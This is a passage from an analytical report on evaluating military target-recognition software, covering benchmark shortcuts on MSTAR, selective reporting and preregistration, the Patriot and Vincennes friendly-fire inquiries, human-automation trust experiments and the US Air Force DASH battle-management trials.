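| Polarisation | One setting | Three other settings | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Direction of view | 0–60° | 60–360° | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| Scene | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 16.5% | 33.6% |

(Polarisation is the orientation of the radio waves that the radar sends and receives.)

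Changes to the sensor's settings lower the best models' scores by about 7 to 12 points, while a new scene or direction of view lowers them by more than 60. These comparisons are imperfect because every row after the first also has far fewer training images, but the frequency test has a similar shortage and the best score there is still 89%. The tests don't include a different radar or a coarser resolution, so they probably understate the effect of changing sensors. The 96% in the first row may also be too high. Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts some of them in both the training and test sets.

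Shaya repeated the erasing test on this collection. On the standard split, a network given only images with the vehicle erased scored 63.3%. When the scene changed, a network trained on whole images scored 22.8%, and one trained only on the area around the vehicle scored 30.8%, so the wider background had lowered accuracy. But 30.8% is still very poor, and most of the loss remains unexplained. One reason may be that the "vehicle-only" images still contained a lot of background. Each was a square 80 pixels wide, while the box around a typical vehicle was only 45 pixels wide, so about two thirds of the square was ground or shadow. Liu and colleagues also point to buildings and trees that hide part of a vehicle or add their own reflections.

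Pretraining on more radar data did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched ConvNeXt on whole images in both standard tests. When Shaya trained the two on background alone, SARATR-X did better by 4 to 6 points, which suggests that it had learned to recognize terrain well.

The angle experiments bear most directly on military practice, where a system compares new images with a reference library. Shaya held the amount of training data constant and varied only the depression angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. MSTAR's standard gap is only 2°.

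Real libraries have gaps for some vehicles and not for others, and the network did worse on the missing vehicles than when all vehicles had a gap. In one test, no vehicle had training images within 45° of the test angle, and accuracy was 22.4%. Shaya then added training images at the test angle for 30 of the 40 classes. Accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 classes. For these ten, an analyst would usually get the name of a familiar but wrong vehicle. Shaya suggests that the system refer a case to an analyst whenever the nearest reference image for a candidate is too far away in angle, which is easy to check because the angle of every image is known.

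There is less evidence on vehicle variants. Camus and colleagues trained models on simulated images and tested them on real ones, as a military might for an enemy vehicle it has never been able to photograph. In an earlier study, the simulations had copied the test vehicles down to their equipment, and the best method reached 91% accuracy. The same method scored 20% with off-the-shelf computer models of the vehicles, whose turrets and fuel barrels did not match the real ones. The earlier study had also aligned each real image with its simulated counterpart, so the vehicles were not the only difference. Randomly shifting the training images raised that method's score to 31%, and the team's own approach, which varied the training images much more aggressively, reached 75%.

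Opponents may also try to deceive a classifier deliberately, which Zhou and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems.

### Choosing the score afterwards

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of MSTAR's standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones. With this many tests to choose from, a developer can report a good result without fabricating anything. For example, a team that tests at both of the steeper angles but publishes only the 30° result will typically report 98% accuracy and omit the 76% it got at the other angle.

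The choice of metric can matter even more. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, show this with one social media dataset and one type of model. Predicting whether a post will be shared at least ten times gives an accuracy close to 100%, mainly because very few posts are shared that often. Predicting how many times a post will be shared explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had tried both would be tempted to publish only the first result.

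*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) examined a similar case in drone-detection software, an uncertainty signal meant to warn operators of false positives. The signal's overall score came mostly from easy cases, in which the detector had little confidence anyway. Among confident detections, the ones an operator would act on, the signal was no better at identifying errors than the detector's ordinary score.

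Reusing the test images also inflates results. Suppose a team tests 20 models on 200 images, and each has a true accuracy of 90%. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about two points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score around 94% on average, but only 90% on new images. With MSTAR's 3,203 test images, the gain would be only about one point, but that is enough to change the order of good methods, which score 99% on this test.

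The usual rule is therefore to use the test set only once, after making all decisions about the model. MSTAR's test images have been public for more than 25 years, so most researchers can no longer follow this rule strictly.

### Preregistering counter-drone tests

In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) propose preregistration as a remedy for machine learning systems that detect and stop drones. Anyone who puts such a system on the market would have to record the research design in advance, along with later updates, so that the buyer could compare the advertised accuracy with the plan. The proposal builds on earlier work by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt.

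Their argument rests on two invented cases. In the first, a start-up wins a public contract with a radar model that tested well in towns and in the countryside, but every drone in its data had fixed wings. Attackers then send a drone with rotors to a public event, and the system misses it. In the second, an army requires at least 85% accuracy. The reported figure meets that requirement, but an employee of the manufacturer has manipulated it, and all the training data came from clear, dry days. The manufacturer refuses to disclose its research design, citing trade secrets. A hailstorm sets off the system too early, the crew has no time to reload, and the base is destroyed.

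Janssens and Middeldorp do not say in detail what a registration should contain, but Hofman and colleagues have a usable template with two stages. Before training, developers write down the question, the data, the split between training and test sets, the metrics and the methods they will compare. Before testing, they record the finished model, any changes of plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data. Following this template would make it much harder to switch metrics quietly or drop the 45° result, but it depends on people keeping to the plan. When Hofman and colleagues tried the template with six doctoral students and asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three described going back to the test data.

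Preregistration would help less in the two invented cases than Janssens and Middeldorp suggest. The start-up's problem is distribution shift. A registered plan might have revealed that all the drones had fixed wings, but only if the form had a question about drone types and the buyer saw why the answer mattered. It would not have added rotor drones to the data. The same limit applies to MSTAR, whose standard test has had a published protocol since 1998. A team could register that protocol, follow it exactly and truthfully report 99% accuracy from a model that relies heavily on the grass in the background.

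In the army's case, an employee willing to falsify results may also be willing to falsify a form. The trade-secrets problem is easier to solve. Existing registration sites let authors keep a time-stamped plan private, and an army can make access to it a condition of the contract, but it has to do so before it buys. Janssens and Middeldorp also write that a commander must be able to trust the system's outputs "blindly". No registration could justify that, because at best it shows that a score is an honest result for the conditions in the plan.

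Fraud and unrepresentative data are both reasons to use a test that the developer does not control. *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues, 2024) describes one from the Dutch research institute TNO, which evaluates competing counter-drone products in a controlled setting so that they face comparable drone behaviour. For MSTAR, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf proposed a version of the benchmark with secret test labels. An army buying the radar in the second story could combine the two approaches. It could have the developer register the weather and drone types that the product is meant to handle. The army could then make its own recordings in those conditions, including hail, and release them only after the developer had stopped changing the model.

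## Patriot missile errors in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its software used hand-written rules rather than machine learning, but it still classified radar measurements under labels such as "ballistic missile", and crews acted on those labels. British and American inquiries later examined how this process failed in combat, with a real crew, faulty equipment and crowded airspace, conditions that benchmarks such as MSTAR do not include.

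### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself, received no answer and fired.

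The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The Patriot system classified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft, as it started its descent, met criteria that covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria, like a low threshold on a classifier's score, make false positives more likely.

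The identification friend or foe (IFF) system, in which a transponder on the aircraft answers an electronic query from the ground, should have revealed the mistake. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working, but the Tornado's was not, most likely because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The battery could not fall back on Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. Mode 1 might not have worked either if the whole transponder had lost power.

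The IFF query was also a weaker check than it looks, because the software already counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The missing reply therefore contributed to the wrong label and then seemed to confirm it.

A fuller view of the airspace might have helped, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, not that it fired by itself. Planners had also written the procedures for returning aircraft without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

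According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials at US Central Command, which ran the war, said that the transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, whereas the British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. Both inquiries found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, so stricter compliance would not have prevented the shootdown.

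### The F/A-18

Commanders reacted by putting Patriot launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode and could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that this was meant to let commanders check a target again before anything fired. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, took part in the Army's later study of the shootdowns.

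On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a launch. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know they were in this mode or forgot under pressure. Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

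Accounts differ on what the software got wrong. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley writes that radar interference created a track where there was no missile. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, it found the F/A-18 instead. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, confirms that Patriot classified its target as a ballistic missile, but warns that the data on these incidents are often insufficient to establish exact causes.

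If Hawley is right, a classifier better at telling jets from missiles would not have saved White, because the missile label did not come from his jet. The agreement between the two batteries would also be weak evidence of a missile if the same interference had affected both radars.

Hawley does not give the time available for this decision, but says that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a distant commander to authorise each shot. An Army board still recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. That defence may be too generous, because Central Command found violations of the procedures for readying the launchers, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten version of a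 news report.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot performed very well against ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable one. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for every enemy missile. The board gives the ratio as 4,000 to 1.

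Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in those 41,000 sorties, a false positive rate of one in 20,500, or about 0.005%. That is a thousandth of the 5% rate in the earlier base-rate example, yet two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) killed friendly crews. For 99% of the engagements to be against real missiles, the false positive rate would have had to be about one in 450,000 sorties.

These rates cover the crew and the software together and count only shots. They leave out any wrong label that a crew ignored, so the software's own error rate may have been higher. Sorties are also a rough denominator, because a single flight could pass several radars and the false track on 2 April may have come from interference rather than an aircraft. The board estimated that about 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, enough for even a very unlikely failure to occur.

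### Designed for another war

An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the US deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Firing with very little human involvement made sense for Safeguard because a missed warhead could destroy a city and there were no airliners at that altitude. Patriot works much lower, among friendly and civilian aircraft.

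Army studies had identified the problem before Patriot entered service in 1984, and the first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles moved too fast for a person to control each step. Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war overconfident, kept using automatic mode, and reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the consequences in an unpublished 1992 paper. *Patriot Wars* is therefore partly an account by someone whose warnings were ignored and proved right, but the Defense Science Board reached a similar view of the system.

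The board found that automatic operation and trust in the software would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq launched no such attack in 2003. Patriot had to avoid hitting tens of thousands of aircraft, though its job did not include fighting them, beyond defending itself against anti-radiation missiles.

Tests had revealed at least part of the problem years earlier. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) covers an Army briefing on exercises and tests in the region, which had identified too few aircraft reliably. Some transponders had jammed because they received too many queries at once. The briefing also reported that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to track other aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of operational testing, said that joint tests in the early 1990s had found communications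 faults in air-defence identification. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the poor performance of Mode 4 had never led to a proper fix. More tests of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the Army already had the results.

### USS Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had made a similar mistake, although the ship's main system had the right data. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran also used for military aircraft. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it, killing all 290 people on board.

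The US Navy inquiry recovered data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which show the airliner climbing steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet (U.S. Department of Defense, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988). But in the last half-minute before the decision to fire, a sailor responsible for tracking aircraft repeatedly reported that it was descending. Three others supported this report, though perhaps not independently. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, concluded that the sailor could not have been reading the altitude from the display. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the error. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described the plane as diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

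The airliner was first mistaken for an F-14 when one console briefly showed a military IFF code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The main Aegis system recorded only the airliner's own code. The operator had probably left the query pointed at the airfield, where a military aircraft may have answered. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had then led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort new information to fit that expectation. When one officer suggested that the plane might be commercial, the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement, but the plane remained labeled as an F-14.

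The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time on the gunboats. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude as it changed. The inquiry's senior officers disagreed about how much the report of a rapid descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it probably did not decide the matter, because the plane was close, approached from a military airfield and did not answer warnings. The investigating officer wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information. Nobody can know whether he would have held fire, but the correct altitude would at least have given the crew a reason to doubt that the plane was an F-14.

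The Patriot crew trusted the system when it misidentified the Tornado. This looks like automation bias, which researchers have also studied in experiments. The Vincennes crew, however, believed each other over the correct altitude data for the airliner on their own consoles. Telling crews to trust the system would therefore have been good advice only in the second case. Both crews needed a quick way to check the aircraft's label against information that had not been used to produce it.

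### After the inquiries

The most immediate change came after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but would often have been too slow against a ballistic missile, although no more came. The Defense Science Board wanted a more workable arrangement, with changes to software, displays and training that would give operators more control over a battery's major actions. In 2017 Hawley reported that the Army had added oversight to firing decisions and that similar Air Force restrictions were still in force.

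The Army's briefing said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Government Executive took this as advice against automatic mode, but it may have meant batteries cut off from headquarters, as in the British report. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) describes progress on that problem. The Army had added satellite radios at battalion level and changed the software to classify objects better, but it published no error rates from before and after these changes.

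Britain could do little about Patriot's criteria except send its findings to the Americans and have liaison officers follow up. The RAF called for an IFF check on its own aircraft after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

Training changed less than investigators had hoped. Hawley writes that instructors now use cases like those of 2003 and teach operators to question the system's labels. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still left these jobs before they became really proficient. The same kinds of error still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, had said in 2005 that testing a whole battalion required simulators with realistic numbers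 of targets, including friendly aircraft. A test without friendly aircraft cannot measure how often Patriot units fire on them, the error that killed the three airmen.

After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe recommended that Aegis displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that senior operators confirm any report that changed the crew's understanding of the situation just before firing. Crist suggested that the Navy test how stress affected crews and include overload in its battle simulations. The defense secretary approved the inquiry's recommendations, as amended by the senior officers, in August 1988, but the approval does not show how many of them the Navy carried out.

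Aegis crews can still make this kind of mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another after its crew mistook both for Houthi cruise missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. The Navy blamed the captain's decision, but also found training gaps, a failing data link and faults in the IFF system that affected other ships too. The sailors on watch did not know their IFF was failing, just as the Tornado's crew did not know about the problem with their transponder. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on fixing Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

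## Experiments with people and targeting software

The inquiries into the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns explain why those crews made mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often crews accept a wrong label or reject a right one, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew decides correctly. Experimenters can estimate those rates by giving many people the same task and controlling which labels are wrong.

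A model's own score cannot supply these rates. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question and a person decides whether to accept its answer. Then:

Team accuracy = (a × c) + ((1 − a) × r)

A person using targeting software reaches the right result by accepting a right answer from the software or rejecting a wrong one. If the software is right 95% of the time, and its user accepts 97% of the right answers but rejects 10% of the wrong ones, the team's accuracy is about 93%. Software that is right 90% of the time produces a team accuracy of about 94% if its user accepts 98% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, use the same two software scores, 95% and 90%, to warn that a team may perform worse with the more accurate algorithm.

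### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias and algorithm aversion relative to how reliable the system is, so a single mistake does not prove either. Someone who always follows an adviser that is right 95% of the time will be misled in one of every 20 decisions on average, but may still make better decisions than they would alone.

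*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy inquiry supports a weaker claim, that Aegis had the right data but the crew relied on each other's reports and may never have consciously rejected the data.

### Robot advice in a simulated drone strike

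In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to play the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 places, some occupied by enemies and others by civilian allies. At each place, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for allies. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember the mark and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

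The robot's advice was random. It disagreed in half the trials, whether or not the participant was right, and participants never learned how accurate they or the robot had been. The robot had told them in its introduction, however, that it could make mistakes.

In the first experiment, students in a laboratory worked with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, American adults worked online with one of three on-screen robots.

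| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Missile decisions that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

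The robot's appearance made little difference. The students trusted the projection as much as the physical robot. Online, participants changed their answers in 68% to 69% of disagreements with the two robots that talked throughout, and in 65% of those with a plain machine that gave its advice in a text box.

The online accuracy of 41.3% is hard to reconcile with Holbrook and colleagues' finding that participants were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Both can be true only if more than 75% of first answers were right in the trials where the robot disagreed, compared with 65% overall. That gap is surprisingly large for advice given at random. The share of answers that people changed does not depend on the accuracy figure, and it is high in both experiments.

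It is less clear whether these people were being unreasonable. On average they rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is right 65% of the time and believes that an independent adviser is right 80% of the time should side with the adviser in every disagreement, so the participants' mistake was to believe that the robot was competent.

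Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. But a robot with 80% accuracy would have disagreed with a typical online participant in about five of the 12 trials, and the random one disagreed in six, so nobody could have told them apart on that basis. The experiment is good evidence that people will follow a machine whose quality they can't check, even when they believe lives are at stake in the scenario. It is weaker evidence that they would ignore clear signs of a fault.

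The study also can't show whether people trust machines more than they trust colleagues, because no participant received advice from a human. The task tested memory for ticks and tildes, which Holbrook and colleagues say does not resemble how militaries identify targets.

Participants who had first answered "ally" were less likely to change their minds than those who had first answered "enemy". This is mildly reassuring, because it means the robot was less likely to talk people into a strike than out of one. However, the researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of drone strike damage before the task, and an analyst would not normally see such pictures during a long shift.

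### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In a 2024 study in *International Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz and Kahn compared machine advice with human advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden.

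In eight rounds out of nine, participants answered and then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The recommendation was right half the time, regardless of the description. The remaining rounds were a control, in which participants received no advice and could not revise their first answer. The control therefore does not measure how often people change their minds without advice.

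People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice contradicted their first answer about half the time, so they followed it in at most about 46% of disagreements, less often than in the drone simulation.

Among advisers described as well tested, participants followed the human more often than the AI. This pattern reversed for advisers described as still being tested, so participants did not consistently prefer machines. Describing an adviser as well tested increased the share of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

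Knowledge of AI had a larger effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into an index. Their statistical model predicts that people at the bottom of the index change their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

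This interpretation is hard to support because the study counted every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. The curve therefore shows who relies on AI advice, but not who relies on it too much. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five (53%) in the practice rounds, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose by following advice.

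Horowitz and Kahn justified using the general public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. A later experiment they ran with Laura Resnick Samotin contradicts this.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed the same aircraft task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians.

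The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets changed their answers to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The difference is probably real, but the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes.

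Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful, because they describe selecting rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer but appear to have included nearly every round with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. Only about half of those should have involved a disagreement. The 45% therefore seems to include many people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the advice agreed.

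The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested, whereas the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's reliability. But the descriptions had no connection with reliability in this experiment, since both kinds of adviser were right half the time. Responding to a claim about testing is a good habit when the claim is true, but it would also make the cadets easier to mislead with a figure like the 99% accuracy that models reach on MSTAR.

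Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of their military training and education about AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The gap may also arise because the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI advice familiar. Most cadets have no experience of real targeting work, so the result may not apply to a tired analyst with ten years' service.

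People may be more suspicious of machines when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, people who received advice from a robot often questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the advice blindly. These are self-reports, however, and people influenced by a machine may not realise it or want to admit it. Targeting software also rarely presents its output as moral advice. A label such as "launcher" looks like a fact, although a decision to kill may depend on it.

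### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested software with serving personnel on more realistic problems. In 2025 it held three two-week trials in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH 2 and DASH 3, six companies and one military team wrote software to help battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

The DASH 1 experiment in April focused on determining which actions were possible and permissible against an object, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. The Air Force said AI made this work seven times faster without adding mistakes.

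In the summer, DASH 2 tested choosing a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the trials, said that crews took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts this at 400 times as many plans per minute. But Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

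DASH 3, held in September, involved American, Canadian and British personnel and posed broader problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by Deb Henley for an Air Force public affairs office, reports that crews typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

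| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon for a known target | Plan a full course of action |
| Time taken by crews | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Quality of crews' plans | Similar to the software's | 48% viable |
| Quality of software's plans | 70% valid in one case | 97% viable for the best tool |

The trials continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that after a larger trial in May, the director of the trials, Colonel John Ohlund, described "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" while analysts were still working on the data. In the next trial, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory collected workload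 data and concluded that the Air Force and Space Force face similar decision problems.

### Unusable plans and 97% viability

General Claude's warning about DASH 2 and the 97% from DASH 3 can both be accurate, because they describe different tasks and different selections of software. The warning was about the software's plans in general, while the 97% is the best score among several tools. The 48% appears to describe the crews as a whole, so a fair comparison would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The best tool's score probably also reflects some luck, as the top score does when researchers test many models on one set of images.

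Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the winning company's developers had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. The crews received the same 20 or so pages of documents but had to remember the contents under pressure. In a real operation, new information arrives all the time, so somebody would have to repeat or automate the developers' preparation.

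Ohlund acknowledged that the software had other advantages. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and gave the crews an hour to solve them. To let companies take part without security clearance, the organisers replaced classified performance data with approximations that the crews did not know. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Air Force planners get their ordinary work wrong.

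Weather may have mattered too. General Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 involved weather, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include it, so staff had to announce effects such as a closed airfield themselves. Henley does not report whether the tools had to choose sensors to suit the cloud cover, so the 97% may not account for plans that chose the wrong ones.

A tool can also produce both more good plans and more bad ones. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software in DASH 2 was about as accurate as the crews, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If 70% of plans are valid, a set of ten contains on average seven good plans, more than a crew's three plans could provide, but also three bad ones. Even if 97% are valid, a set of ten has a 26%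 chance of containing at least one bad plan, assuming the errors are independent.

Someone then has to find the bad plan among the software's solutions. In DASH 2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours, so users would have to let the software rank them and look only at the top few. The quality of the ranking would then matter more than the average quality of the plans.

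The most serious gap is in the scoring. Henley gives the DASH 3 percentages without naming the judges, defining "viable and tactically valid" or giving the number of plans. It is also unclear whether the judges knew which plans came from software. If there were few plans, the percentages could be very imprecise. For example, if the crews' 48% meant 12 plans out of 25, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 68%.

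Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in making a plan that forces can carry out. The trials support the modest claim that software can quickly produce options worth a planner's attention. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the options as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation.

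### Measures for human-machine teams

The published DASH 3 figures compare software with people, although the trial's name refers to a team. Henley reports that the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared crews with and without the software, but the results Henley gives are mostly the software's outputs.

David Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and colleagues discussed how to test such teams at a session of the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summit in Seoul in September 2024. Helmer said that many systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally do not check whether people can do this. Testers also often ignore the opposite case, in which a person overrules a machine that was right. These two cases correspond to r and c in the formula for team accuracy, and testers can measure both by recording people's answers before and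 after they see the machine's advice.

They can use the same data to check whether users' trust is well calibrated, meaning that users accept right outputs much more often than wrong ones. A user who accepts both at the same rate is either not checking the outputs (at 90%, for example) or rejecting them at random (at 40%). The session's summary does not name calibrated trust, but the idea follows from its concern with users' understanding of a system.

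Kate Conroy, of the Queensland University of Technology, proposed measuring workload, fatigue and attention with both eye tracking and people's own reports. Using both makes sense because a crew that feels less busy may simply have stopped checking. Eye tracking could show whether an analyst looked at the image before approving its label.

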